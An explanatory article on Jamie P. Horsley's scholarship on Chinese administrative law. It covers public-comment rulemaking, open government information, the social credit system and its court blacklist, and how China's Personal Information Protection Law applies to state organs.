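# Jamie P. Horsley on Chinese administrative law and the regulation of data and algorithms

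## Horsley's career and her work on public comment and open government

Jamie P. Horsley is a lawyer who studies Chinese administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules, issue licenses, impose penalties and answer for their actions. She is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Since 2018 she has written about China's social credit system, its privacy law and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). She came to those subjects from an earlier interest in the procedures that let the Chinese public find out what officials are doing, comment on it and contest it.

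According to her Brookings staff profile, Jamie P. Horsley moved to Beijing in 1981 for the law firm Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, to help companies enter the newly opening Chinese market. She became a partner, then served as commercial attaché at the US embassies in Manila and Beijing, and from 1995 to 1998 ran government relations for China at Motorola. She then consulted on the Carter Center's project on Chinese village elections. She joined Yale's China centre in 2002, led it for more than a decade, and has been at Brookings since 2016. For much of her first two decades in the field, she worked for people who had to live with Chinese rules, and in her writing she still asks, as a practitioner would, what kind of document an official is relying on and who can challenge it.

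### Legal texts, the Party and the two remedies

Chinese legal texts are ranked. The constitution is highest, followed by laws, which the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, and then by the regulations of the State Council, China's central government. According to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), a text is a State Council regulation only if the Premier signed a State Council order promulgating it. Departmental rules, the binding rules of State Council agencies, rank lower. The State Council's *法规规章备案审查条例* (2024), which governs the filing and review of rules, lists ministries, commissions, the central bank and any other institution that a law designates among the bodies that may issue them. Local governments issue their own rules.

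Under the State Council's *国务院关于修改〈规章制定程序条例〉的决定* (2017), a decision amending the procedures for making rules, departmental rules may not reduce people's rights, add to their duties or enlarge the department's own powers without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Regulatory documents, which are the opinions, notices and other guidance that agencies produce in enormous numbers, rank lowest. They do not count as legislation, though agencies treat them as generally binding.

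In *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, Horsley (2019) describes a growing body of Communist Party regulations that bind Party members and increasingly govern matters that state law used to cover. Although Party members make up about 80% of civil servants and 95% of leading officials, the law treats Party and state bodies very differently. A citizen can sue a state agency for failing to perform a statutory duty, but has no such claim against a Party committee. When the Party and the State Council issue a regulation jointly, it counts as a Party regulation and is exempt from the consultation and disclosure duties that apply to state legislation. Horsley thinks that merged party-state bodies, which are single institutions with both a Party name and a state name, may fall outside administrative law altogether.

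A person has two main remedies against a state agency. Administrative reconsideration is an appeal heard within the government, and administrative litigation is a lawsuit in court. Both normally concern a particular act, such as a fine or a refused licence, and a court cannot strike down the State Council regulation or departmental rule behind it. The legislature rewrote the reconsideration law in 2023, and NPC Observer's *Administrative Reconsideration Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists Horsley's commentaries on both drafts. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *China revises the implementing regulation of the administrative reconsideration law* that the State Council has since revised the implementing regulation, effective 1 July 2026.

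### Her central position

Horsley holds that procedural reform can make a one-party government more open and accountable, and that it merits study even as the Party tightens control. She gives her reasons in a 2019 essay, where she writes that the Party maintains a dual system. A "normal" state handles the great majority of civil, commercial, criminal and administrative matters through increasingly sophisticated law. An "exceptional" state deals outside the law with people the Party regards as enemies, and the Party publishes no standard for who counts as one. Someone who looks only at the exceptional state misses most of Chinese people's dealings with their government.

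The Party also wants the normal state to work because it needs economic growth, competent administration and some legitimacy. It cannot settle every pollution permit or land dispute itself, so it delegates to state institutions and then needs ways to keep them in line. Procedures that serve this purpose also let the public request records, criticise drafts and sue agencies. Horsley calls the spread of these mechanisms "one of the most significant Chinese legal reforms of the last 40 years". None of this requires the Party to become liberal. Political scientists who call the system "consultative authoritarianism" describe a similar arrangement, in which rulers collect information and relieve public pressure without giving up power.

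She goes further and suggests that Party oversight of rulemaking may turn out to resemble the work of the US Office of Management and Budget, which checks major agency rules against the president's priorities. The comparison seems generous, because Chinese courts, unlike American ones, cannot strike down a rule afterwards. Horsley herself calls it "concerning" that Party leadership is encroaching on the normal state, and she notes that by June 2019 the Party had published only half of the hundreds of documents that two of its top commissions had reportedly approved. Her argument therefore applies where state bodies make the decisions, and it weakens as decisions move into Party bodies.

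### The 2018 rules on public comment

Horsley has written about notice and comment, the practice of publishing a draft rule and inviting the public to respond before adopting it. In December 2017 the State Council amended two sets of procedures from 2001, one for making its own regulations and one for departmental and local rules. The amendments took effect in May 2018. Horsley translated the revised procedures for State Council regulations, and the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020) credits her translation. She analysed both sets in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, published in The Regulatory Review.

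Rulemaking begins with an annual plan. The State Council must ask the public for suggestions for its plan, while departments and local governments may do so but don't have to. All of them must publish their finished plans.

The agency in charge then writes a draft. The main change is that it must publish most drafts and accept written comments, normally for at least 30 days. However, the State Council can decide not to publish a draft regulation, and an agency need not publish a draft rule that must stay secret. Article 13 of the *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), which sets the procedures for State Council regulations, requires a comment period that is "generally" no shorter than 30 days, but gives no example of an exception. Foreign companies had wanted 60 to 90 days, partly to allow for translation.

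How binding this is remains debatable. Horsley describes a mandate, but Steven Balla and Zhoudan Xie, in a commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University, call the 30 days a recommendation and say that regulators still decide case by case whether to consult at all. The text better supports Horsley on publication, which is the default unless there is a decision against it, and Balla and Xie on the length of the period.

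In the third stage, a legal affairs office examines the draft. At the national level, the Ministry of Justice has done this since a reorganisation in 2018. It may publish the draft for a second round of comments, and it may shelve the draft or send it back if the drafting agency skipped the required consultation. Hearings are optional for State Council regulations, but the amendments made them compulsory for controversial departmental and local rules. The final stage is decision and promulgation.

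Article 17 requires the drafting agency to report to the State Council on the consultation, the main disagreements and how it handled them, and Article 24 requires the legal affairs office to study all opinions seriously. No article requires officials to tell the public how they handled the comments. Horsley found this omission "particularly disappointing" because the Party and the State Council had both endorsed feedback to commenters, and because an agency that already writes an internal explanation could publish one with little extra work.

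There is also no clear way to enforce the comment period. A person who thinks a regulation or rule conflicts with higher law can ask the legislature's Standing Committee or the State Council to review it. Someone might also sue an agency over a procedural failure that infringed their rights, but Horsley doubted that courts would consider the 30-day requirement concrete enough for such a suit. The same amendments made Party approval and Party policy part of rulemaking. Horsley called this a disturbing trend but still considered the amendments as a whole to be progress.

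### Requests for government records

Public comment is of limited use if people cannot see the information the government holds. The Open Government Information (OGI) Regulations, issued by the State Council in 2007 and in effect since May 2008, require agencies from the central government down to the townships to publish information and answer requests for it. Guangzhou was the first to try this, in 2002. In *Open government developments in China*, Horsley reports that by the end of 2018 the government had published nearly 72 million records on its own initiative and received some 3.8 million requests. Dissatisfied requesters can seek reconsideration or sue. In one analysis of 5,000 court decisions, requesters won at least partly in over a third, though often the court only ordered the agency to answer again.

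The 2019 revision made disclosure the norm, so an agency that withholds a record needs an exemption to justify it. The State Council dropped the "needs test", which had let officials ask why a requester wanted the information. It also removed the threat of sanctions for officials who release something that "should not be disclosed", which had made refusal the safer choice. In exchange, agencies gained clearer exemptions for internal administrative records, deliberative or unfinished work, and law enforcement information.

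Horsley treats the exemptions mainly as a gain in clarity and notes that other countries recognise similar ones. But they also hinder her own programme, because the papers that would show how an agency weighed public comments are largely deliberative. The OGI Regulations are therefore unlikely to provide the feedback that the rulemaking procedures leave out.

When a request concerns a company, the agency must notify the company, which has 15 business days to object. A reasonable objection should normally defeat the request. The agency then balances the likely harm against a public interest that the regulations do not define. The company can sue to stop a release but, unlike in the United States, no provision guarantees it a waiting period in which to do so.

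### Curbing regulatory documents

An agency that finds rulemaking slow has always been able to issue a notice instead. Horsley wrote about this problem in *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents*, published in The Regulatory Review in May 2019. Such regulatory documents, called "red-headed" after their letterhead, number in the millions by a conservative estimate. They have imposed fees, standards and certification requirements, and at least one forbade employees to take a vacation.

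In May 2018 the State Council tried to close this route with a circular. Agencies must assess whether a "significant" document is needed and feasible, consult the public, obtain a legal review and decide on the document collectively. They cannot enforce it until they publish it. Without a legal basis, such a document may not create a licence or a penalty, restrict competition, or add to people's obligations. The circular does not define "significant", but it requires consultation when a document touches the public's "vital interests" or has a major effect on their rights. It sets no minimum period for consultation. As an example of the result, Horsley cites a draft on incentives for model individuals, which the country's main planning agency published with 15 days for comment.

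Regulatory documents are nonetheless easier to challenge in court than higher-ranking legal texts. A person who sues over an agency's action can ask the court to review the document on which the agency relied, and in 2018 the Supreme People's Court set out grounds for such challenges, including excess of authority and failure to publish. Horsley hoped that this "incidental review" might gradually widen judicial review as a whole, but the early experience was poor. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, presented draft findings on administrative litigation in December 2016. He thought it was enjoying its best period ever, but found that review of normative documents, the wider category that includes regulatory documents, was among the tasks that had "been evaded". His assessment predates the Supreme People's Court's instructions, so it gives more reason to doubt judges' habits than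 the instructions themselves.

### Who comments, and who gets an answer

The Foreign Investment Law of March 2019 attracted unusually close attention from people with money at stake. Because it is a law, the legislature ran the consultation and the State Council's procedures did not apply. The comment period was long, at 61 days, although slowing investment and trade tension with the United States hurried the drafting. In *Rulemaking in China*, Barry, of the US-China Business Council, puts the response at 1,399 submissions from 391 "persons", a term that includes organisations. Horsley remarked that this "doesn't seem like a whole lot".

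She was surely right that the number of comments was small for a law that remade the rules for every foreign investor in China, but it was large by the standards of Chinese consultation. Balla and Xie examined hundreds of consultations by the Ministry of Commerce and the city of Guangzhou and found that most drew fewer than ten comments. The outlier was a Guangzhou proposal on after-school programmes in elementary schools, which drew 4,807 as parents supported it and teachers objected. Low numbers are common in the United States too. One analysis they cite found a median of 13 comments on proposals by the Department of Transportation.

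The comments on the investment law had some effect. Anna Ashton of the US-China Business Council said that the authorities left out foreign groups' specific wording but changed provisions to reflect its spirit, and drafters added a ban on regulators disclosing trade secrets. Horsley was less positive, writing that some provisions changed but that neither the procedure nor the final text satisfied business. Barry also records complaints Horsley had collected about consultation in general, including notices that appeared days after the comment period had begun, drafts posted in obscure places, and web forms too small for a serious comment.

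One well-connected lobby is weak evidence about everyone else, so Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Notice the Comment* how often agencies respond to comments at all. In 2020 they audited the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 subnational governments. Only 16 of the 58 posted both comments, at least in summary, and responses to them. Just two of the 16 were ministries, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank. The Ministry of Commerce, which Balla and Xie had earlier singled out as a model, was not among the 16.

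The team gathered 1,233 consultations held by these 16 organisations between 2004 and 2020. The organisations had publicly responded to 599 of them, or 49%. For the rest, they had disclosed nothing, not even whether anyone had commented. Responses that the team could date came an average of 49 days after the comment period closed. Of the 382 responses that took a position, 72% accepted all or most of the comments and 63% gave reasons. In one of the terser responses, on inland shipping safety, the Ministry of Transport reported that it had received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, and thanked the public for its support.

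The two ministries did worse than the local governments on several measures. They took about 42 days longer to respond, wrote about 626 characters less (the average response was 703 characters) and agreed less often. A second dataset covered 653 individual comments that received specific replies from seven subnational governments. Officials agreed with 40% and disagreed with 49% of the comments on which they took a side, and gave reasons 85% of the time. Longer comments and negative ones got more attention, but the finding about negative comments is based on only about two dozen cases, 4% of the comments that the team could classify.

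These figures support a modest version of Horsley's position. Some agencies read comments and explain themselves without a legal duty to do so, which makes her proposed duty look workable. But the 49% comes from the organisations that were already the most forthcoming, and the rate across all 58 is probably lower, even allowing for old responses that websites may have deleted. The study also does not isolate the effect of the 2018 amendments. Balla and Xie's data suggest that the amendments partly codified existing practice, since the Ministry of Commerce's average comment period had already reached 30 days in the years from 2013.

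It is harder to establish whether a response reflects a changed decision, and Balla and colleagues accept that much of this responsiveness could be "window dressing". But they cite the government's 2008 consultation on health care reform, in which a provision was more likely to change between the draft and final versions when more comments favored the change.

### The 2026 revision

The State Council has again rewritten the procedures for making its own regulations. Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 838 on 15 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The new version has 48 articles, up from 40. The Ministry of Justice had published a draft for 30 days of comment in June 2025, and Horsley prepared an annotated translation.

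A ministry official explained the changes in a People's Daily interview (Zhang, 2026). The procedures now explicitly require the making of regulations to uphold the Party's leadership, whereas the 2017 version required regulations to implement the Party's line and policies. Drafting agencies must consult widely, including with citizens, companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce. They must also assess a regulation's timing and likely effects and explain its risks. If the State Council's legal department, in practice the Ministry of Justice, thinks during its review that a draft raises a constitutional question, it must seek the view of the working bodies of the legislature's Standing Committee.

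The most consequential addition may be a fast track. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) describes it as covering regulations that the Party and state urgently need and the public eagerly awaits, that are limited in scope, and that involve no significant dispute among the parties concerned. NPC Observer's account of the 2025 draft does not mention the last two conditions, so the drafters seem to have narrowed the fast track. Those conditions have a precedent in the 2017 procedures, which let the State Council approve a draft without discussing it at an executive meeting if its scope was narrow or everyone agreed. If "the parties concerned" means government departments, a regulation could qualify as undisputed before the public has seen it.

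Neither official account mentions letting fast-tracked regulations skip or shorten the comment period. The changes they list also don't include a duty to tell commenters how their views were handled. Horsley had called the absence of such a duty disappointing eight years earlier. The revision also leaves departmental rules to separate procedures.

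## Her case against the image of a national social credit score

In October 2018 Mike Pence, then US vice president, warned that China's rulers planned to have a "Social Credit Score" in place by 2020, which he described as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". In the speech, *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (2018), he quoted the Chinese government's plan, which promised to make it hard for "the discredited to take a single step".

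Others had described such a score for years. The Conversation's early account, *China's plan to put two-faced citizens on credit blacklist isn't all that foreign*, reported that China meant to score each of its 1.3 billion citizens by 2020, using traffic violations, shopping and social networks. An October 2016 press account that the academic mailing list MCLC circulated as *Social credit system relies on big data* described a score for people's political, commercial, social and legal "credit", but reported that the government had not announced how it would calculate one.

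In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, published in Foreign Policy in November 2018, Horsley argued that no authority was giving each citizen a single score that would determine every aspect of life, "at least not yet". She agreed that the Chinese state was collecting a vast amount of information on its citizens and that its surveillance was invasive.

She returned to the subject in *Jamie Horsley on Data Privacy and China's Social Credit System*, an interview for the Carter Center's U.S.-China Perception Monitor. The interview is undated, but it refers to the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022 and to a symposium held in September, so it dates from autumn 2023 at the earliest.

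### How the system works

The social credit system grew out of an effort to build trust between strangers in a new market economy. When Horsley joined Yale in 2002, the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office wanted help studying American consumer credit reporting. The Yale team called the work the Social Trust Project because the Chinese word for credit also means trust. *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007), a policy document from the State Council's General Office translated by DigiChina, linked social credit to the market economy. The State Council's 2014 plan set out a much wider system, to be ready by 2020.

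National documents did not define "social credit", so Horsley inferred from them that it meant complying with legal obligations in social and economic life and performing contracts. Shenzhen's social credit regulations define it in almost the same way.

In practice, an agency records that a company or person has broken a rule and shares the record with other agencies. For a serious offence, it may also put the offender on a blacklist, which appears on the national website Credit China. Other agencies then impose restrictions under joint punishment agreements. In Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019), Jeremy Daum, Horsley's colleague at Yale, gives the example of a company that the food regulator blacklists for selling tainted food. The blacklisting can count against the company's application to run a securities business. There are also "red lists" for the trustworthy.

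### What Horsley thought people had got wrong

Horsley thought the main error was believing that a national score existed. She wrote that the system gives out no scores or grades of its own and does not rate anyone's social credit as good or bad. It puts people and companies on lists for particular offences, such as fraud or serious pollution.

She traced the belief in a national score to several sources. Sesame Credit, a program run by the payment company Ant Financial, gave its customers scores and rewards, and foreign observers thought it was a forerunner of a government scheme. In 2015 the central bank authorised eight companies, some with similar scoring programs, to seek licences for credit reporting, but none qualified. In 2018 it licensed a new agency, Baihang Credit, with all eight as shareholders. A few dozen towns and cities also computed scores, mainly to give rewards. Companies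 have universal social credit codes, but these are identification numbers. Translators often translated the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring", although the central bank's standard reports contain no score.

She also denied that the system collected data on everyone. She said adults were unlikely to be in it unless they ran or represented a business, had a loan or credit card, had broken the law or had defaulted on a judgment. Borrowers and cardholders are a large group, so this is somewhat at odds with her later statement that most individuals are not covered. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the later one does not count the central bank's confidential financial records.

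Finally, she rejected the idea that shopping, social behaviour or political loyalty affected a person's official standing. Private programs did consider shopping and social behaviour, but only for customers who opted in. She said government punishments, including those under local regulations, relied on published legal standards.

### The court blacklist

The travel bans that made the system notorious come from the courts. According to Horsley, the top court was frustrated that many people ignored orders to pay, so it created a public list of these people, which went online in 2013. Unsatisfied judgments kept increasing at first, from 3.4 million cases in 2013 to 4.8 million two years later, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016).

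According to China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018), a man who loses a lawsuit and does not pay goes on the list only if he has also acted dishonestly, for instance by falsifying evidence. The court then publishes his name and part of his identity card number, and passes the information to government departments, banks and companies, which restrict what he can do. He may be unable to buy plane or first-class train tickets, or to get credit. Daum notes that such travel restrictions are essentially unique to this list.

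The court should remove a defaulter from the list if he pays. In its first months the list held 55,920 defaulters, and the court had already deleted 1,669 who complied, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs, travel and credit*. Horsley says a defaulter who truly cannot pay needs to work out an arrangement with the court. Courts have evidently had trouble telling such people from those who refuse to pay, because the top court published model cases on the distinction in July 2025. *Reflections on the Fundamental Role of Trust AND/AS Worthiness in Social Ordering* (2025) discusses these cases.

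Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, wrote in 2021 in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* that these defaulters made up about 75% of everyone blacklisted nationally. He repeats the top court's estimate that the system had helped recover 17.08 billion yuan, but warns that officials have reasons to inflate such numbers. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, reports a continuing decline in the number of people added to the list. The courts are still harsh on the worst cases, and in 2025 they held 4,461 people criminally accountable for refusing to comply with rulings.

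### Her own criticisms

Horsley also criticized the real system. She called public shaming and joint punishment, which adds further penalties for offences the law already punishes, "controversial and problematic". The standards for blacklisting were not always clear, and agencies did not always tell people that they had been listed or give them a chance to object.

Removal from the blacklist could also fail. One man discovered that his bank was unaware of his removal only when it rejected his credit card application. Relatives suffered too. One student wrongly lost his university place because his father had not repaid a bank loan. Administrative lawyers look for failures like these, which can happen without a score.

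She also worried about data leaks. In a survey she cites, 85% of respondents said their data had leaked, in some cases including bank details. China had no general privacy law at the time. It adopted one in 2021, though how far it restrains government agencies is disputed.

Horsley could not rule out a future "global citizen score" based on opaque algorithms and used for political purposes. She doubted it would happen because the Party had plenty of other tools against its opponents, and because the blacklists used such different standards that a combined score would mean little to a regulator.

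In the 2018 article, Horsley pointed out that China outlaws reporting on protests, spreading online rumours and, in Xinjiang, growing "abnormal beards", and that such offences could lead to social credit punishments. In the interview, she said that when the state fines or jails someone for speech, the system can help enforce what Americans would consider illiberal laws. The system can therefore take political offences into account even though it may not assess political loyalty. Daum also takes the view that a system that only enforces the law is no more liberal than the law itself.

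Otherwise the interview is the more favourable of the two. Horsley called the system "a rather brilliant regulatory innovation" and stressed that people could now correct wrong information and get off a list after a fixed period. She also narrowed her central claim to say that the system produced no "overall numeric scores, per se, and certainly not on individuals". This wording does not rule out grading companies.

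### Local pilots and the case against reassurance

Other specialists broadly agree with her. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the system fragmented, barely digitised and aimed mostly at businesses. The 28 demonstration cities he studied claimed to hold 10 billion pieces of data in total, but one department supplied 90% of Anqing's uploads, and many departments in Hefei uploaded no more than a hundred items a week. A Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better*, finds that the Party's technological vision often clashed with what officials built.

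The city pilots are harder to fit into Horsley's account. According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2018), Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each of its 740,000 adult residents on 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained points for volunteering or giving to charity. Grades ran from A+++ to D, and top residents got cheaper heating and better loan terms. Daum maintains that residents lost points only for breaking legal obligations and that most had never heard of the schemes. But Brussee reports that volunteers in Rongcheng noted which neighbours quarrelled or left snow on their porches, and that the city of Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments. If that is right, some cities did score social and political behaviour, and Horsley's claim about published legal standards was too broad at the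 local level.

In 2019 the central government said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Wenzhou switched to a rewards-only scheme that year, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards. Brussee compares the remaining schemes to airline loyalty programs. These changes fit Horsley's doubts about a future national score, but they also show that foreign concern about the pilots was not just a misunderstanding.

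Critics have a better argument when they leave scores aside. Kobie (2019), in *The complicated truth about China's social credit system*, judged the reality "more complicated — and in some ways, worse" than the dystopian comparisons. Brussee himself gives examples of why it might be worse. One city blacklisted a person whose online comments had supposedly caused panic about a COVID-19 outbreak, and officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who protested against Mandarin-language teaching. RUSI's *Social credit is just one part of China's new state control* (2018) raises the concern that the state can tie all kinds of information to a personal ID number. Horsley mentions the same numbers mainly to explain, correctly, that they are not scores, but this does not answer the concern.

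Horsley could accept most of this, since she had named several of the dangers herself, and her article is less reassuring than its headline.

### The documents of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued Opinions on improving the system. These allow localities and departments to evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards and without using private or non-credit information. There is still no national score for citizens, so Horsley's central claim holds. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) agrees that there is no such score but finds that citizens are no better protected from state control.

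For companies, her 2018 statement that the system produces no grades is out of date. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) has the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, give companies a general evaluation, to which sector regulators add their own. The standard grades are A to D, and agencies must repeat evaluations at least once a year. Agencies may use numerical scores if they define the range for each grade. A company with a general D cannot get an A from its sector regulator. The grades affect how closely regulators supervise a company and may influence subsidies.

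Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) emphasises easier financing for small firms, and the plan bars agencies from using grades to cut public services that companies are legally entitled to. Even so, for companies, a common scale removes part of the practical obstacle Horsley saw to a general score.

Coverage is widening too. The Opinions call for a system covering "all types of entities" and for credit management of lawyers, doctors, teachers, domestic workers and people who work in the platform economy, among others. They also make data sharing between agencies the norm.

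Several changes respond to problems Horsley had identified. Ministries must now set out in departmental rules how someone gets on and off a serious blacklist. Any measure that reduces rights or adds duties needs a basis in a law, a State Council regulation or a local regulation. Once someone has cleared a bad record through "credit repair", agencies must promptly delist them and lift the restrictions. The NDRC's detailed repair measures took effect on 1 April 2026, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. The written rules are better, but a bank that isn't told of a removal could still refuse someone a credit card. A company that disputes its grade must complain to the department that gave it, and the 2026 plan does not mention reconsideration or a lawsuit.

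Meanwhile, the number of blacklists is growing. The Opinions add them for real estate, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and in July 2026 China.com.cn reported new blacklist rules for finance. The internet list could matter most for speech, because the Opinions also call for credit supervision of livestreamers and people who publish on their own online accounts. The Opinions do not specify which offences will count.

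The Party and the State Council can create a new field for blacklisting with just a policy document. Horsley worries elsewhere about this kind of reliance on Party documents. A national social credit law could set firmer limits, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The official preview of the year's legislative plan, quoted by Changhao in *2025 Recording & Review Report*, also omitted it, although the preview did not name every bill.

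## Whether China's privacy law limits the state

Chinese agencies keep personal records for policing, welfare, licensing and public health, as well as social credit. According to The China Project's *China’s data legislation matures* (2022), legal scholars argued for a general privacy law from at least the mid-2000s, but government bodies and state-owned enterprises then held most of the data and had little interest in legal limits on themselves. Large-scale data theft and fraud later increased pressure for a law. In a notorious 2016 case, 18-year-old Xu Yuyu died of a heart attack after losing her college savings to a telephone scam.

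China's legislature released a draft Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in October 2020. While most commentators focused on what it meant for companies, Horsley examined what it would require of state organs, a term that covers legislatures, courts, procuratorates (the public prosecutors) and military commissions as well as administrative agencies. Her article, *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?*, appeared in January 2021 on DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The legislature passed the law that August, and it took effect on 1 November.

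### Duties and exceptions in the draft

Article 34 of the draft allowed a state organ to handle personal information only under powers and procedures set out in a law or a State Council regulation, and only as far as its statutory duties required. Article 35 required the organ to notify people and get their consent. Article 36 barred the organ from publishing the information or giving it to others unless the person agreed or a law or State Council regulation allowed it. Horsley read "others" to include other state organs. On that reading, the article could have slowed the government's drive to get agencies to share data, which then rested on policy documents rather than law.

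Exceptions removed much of the consent requirement. Article 13 allowed information to be handled without consent when necessary to perform statutory duties, respond to a public health emergency, or protect life or property in an emergency. Article 35 also excused state organs from notice and consent where the law required secrecy or where these would impede their work. Horsley presumed that this would apply to national security and law enforcement. The agency itself would first judge whether notice would impede its work, and a person who never received notice would be unlikely to contest that judgment.

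The remaining limit was the necessity requirement in Article 34. It has no exceptions of its own, but how much it restricts an agency depends on the statute that defines the agency's duties, and Horsley noted that those duties are broad.

### One complaint, remedy by remedy

Suppose a city housing bureau holds a false record about a woman and has passed it to other agencies. She could first ask the bureau to correct it under Article 46 of the draft. This was the best-supported remedy Horsley found, because the OGI Regulations already let people request corrections to government records about themselves and contest the answer. But those regulations cover only administrative agencies, so they would not help someone correct a false record held by a court.

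If the bureau refused, she could complain under Article 61 to the department responsible for data protection, which had to handle the complaint promptly and tell her the outcome. She could also use the online petition channels that most state organs run. But the department could side with the bureau, and both might belong to the same city government.

Under Article 64, the bureau's superiors or the data protection department were to order it to correct a violation and to discipline the officials responsible. Horsley pointed out that Chinese law already provided for internal redress of this kind. The woman would have no control over it. Article 64 mentions no fine, whereas a company could be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue.

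She might then sue for compensation under Article 65. Horsley thought that individuals should be entitled to sue agencies on this basis, but the draft set out no procedure. In December 2020 the Supreme People's Court had added disputes over privacy and personal information to its list of civil causes of action but not to its administrative list, so it was unclear whether judges would accept a case against an agency. A suit against a security body would be harder still, because Chinese courts cannot hear administrative lawsuits about national defence or foreign policy and are reluctant to rule on national security. Horsley doubted that any formal remedy existed against a legislature or a court unless another law set out a clear procedure.

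The last route was public interest litigation under Article 66, in which a procuratorate sues over harm to many people. Beijing's Party committee and city government had just endorsed such suits over personal information, against agencies as well as private defendants. But prosecutors decide whether to sue, and one woman's housing record would not qualify. Prosecutors can also charge officials who leak or sell data, and Horsley noted that they had charged police officers, but charging corrupt individuals does not address excessive data collection by an agency.

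Horsley concluded that applying the draft to all state organs reflected "a largely aspirational intent at present", and that formal challenges to agencies seldom succeed. But she thought China was building a legal structure to which it could add further duties, and that parts of it already worked, such as the privacy limits that courts enforced in OGI lawsuits. She wanted agencies to publish their compliance audits and detailed rules on what they collect and why. She also wanted the final law to "explicitly grant citizens the legal tools" to enforce their privacy rights against the state. Her optimism was about checks on the government's "ordinary operations", which recalls her earlier distinction between the normal and the exceptional state.

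### What changed in the final law

Horsley had asked for at least one more round of public comment, and the legislature held one on a second draft in April 2021, according to China Briefing's *China’s Personal Information Protection Law*. The table compares the articles she discussed, using DigiChina's translations of the October 2020 draft and the adopted law. Horsley contributed corrections to the translation of the adopted law.

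| Subject | Draft | Adopted law | Effect on state organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and necessity | Art. 34 | Art. 34 | No real change |
| Notice and consent | Art. 35 | Art. 35 | Must still notify; no longer told to get consent |
| Publishing data or giving it to others | Art. 36 | None; general rules in Arts. 23 and 25 | Specific ban removed |
| Automated decisions | Art. 25 | Art. 24 | Right to an explanation now depends on a decision's major effect, not on the person's belief that it has one |
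| Cameras in public places | Art. 27 | Art. 26 | Images only for public security, unless the person separately consents |
| Access to one's own records | Art. 45 | Art. 45 | New ground for refusal |
| Correction and deletion | Arts. 46, 47 | Arts. 46, 47 | Little change |
| Refused requests | Art. 49 | Art. 50 | New right to sue |
| Audits | Art. 53 | Art. 54 | Still no duty to publish them |
| Complaints | Art. 61 | Art. 65 | No real change |
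| Internal correction and discipline | Art. 64 | Art. 68 | Staff of data protection departments also face sanctions for abuse or neglect |
| Compensation | Art. 65 | Art. 69 | Still no procedure for claims against agencies |
| Public interest litigation | Art. 66 | Art. 70 | Designated consumer organisations may sue too |

The loss of draft Article 36 probably matters more than the loss of the consent requirement in Article 35, since Article 13 had already excused agencies from getting consent when performing their statutory duties. The general rules still require separate consent before anyone publishes personal information or passes it on, and Article 33 applies the law to state organs. But the last paragraph of Article 13 now waives consent where handling the information is necessary for statutory duties. An agency can therefore argue that a general duty justifies sharing a file, whereas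 the draft would have required it to find a law or regulation that permitted the transfer.

The adopted law also weakened people's access to their own records. The draft let an agency refuse access if the law required secrecy or made notice unnecessary. Article 45 of the adopted law also lets it refuse when notice would impede its duties.

The main gain is Article 50, which lets a person file a lawsuit "according to the law" if a handler of personal information rejects her request to exercise her rights. Because the privacy law applies to state organs, the woman with the false housing record now has a statutory right to go to court when the bureau refuses to correct it. This is the closest the legislature came to what Horsley had asked for. But Article 50 leaves the procedure to other laws, which do not provide one for suits against legislatures or courts, and it covers refused requests but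 not the original decision to collect the data.

The compensation article, Article 69, still doesn't explain how someone would claim against an agency, which had troubled Horsley. Another English translation, the International Center for the Rule of Law on the Internet's *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), uses the term "tort liability", which comes from private lawsuits. Citizens got one of the tools Horsley wanted, but it works best against the ordinary agencies that they could already sue.

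### Whether the gaps are deliberate

Other specialists put more weight on what the law leaves out. The China Project describes "wide carve-outs" that let government departments obtain personal data as long as they stay within their statutory duties. EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China* finds that the law's section on state bodies gives them wide discretion. Both contrast the PIPL with European law, which treats privacy as a fundamental right, and maintain that the idea of such rights does not meaningfully exist in China's legal order.

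Rogier Creemers, who co-translated the law for DigiChina, takes a more qualified view in *China's emerging data protection framework* (2022). He sees Article 35 as balancing the need to discipline government departments against the need to keep the police and security services free to conduct surveillance. If he is right, the weaknesses Horsley found are deliberate, and later rules will not fix them.

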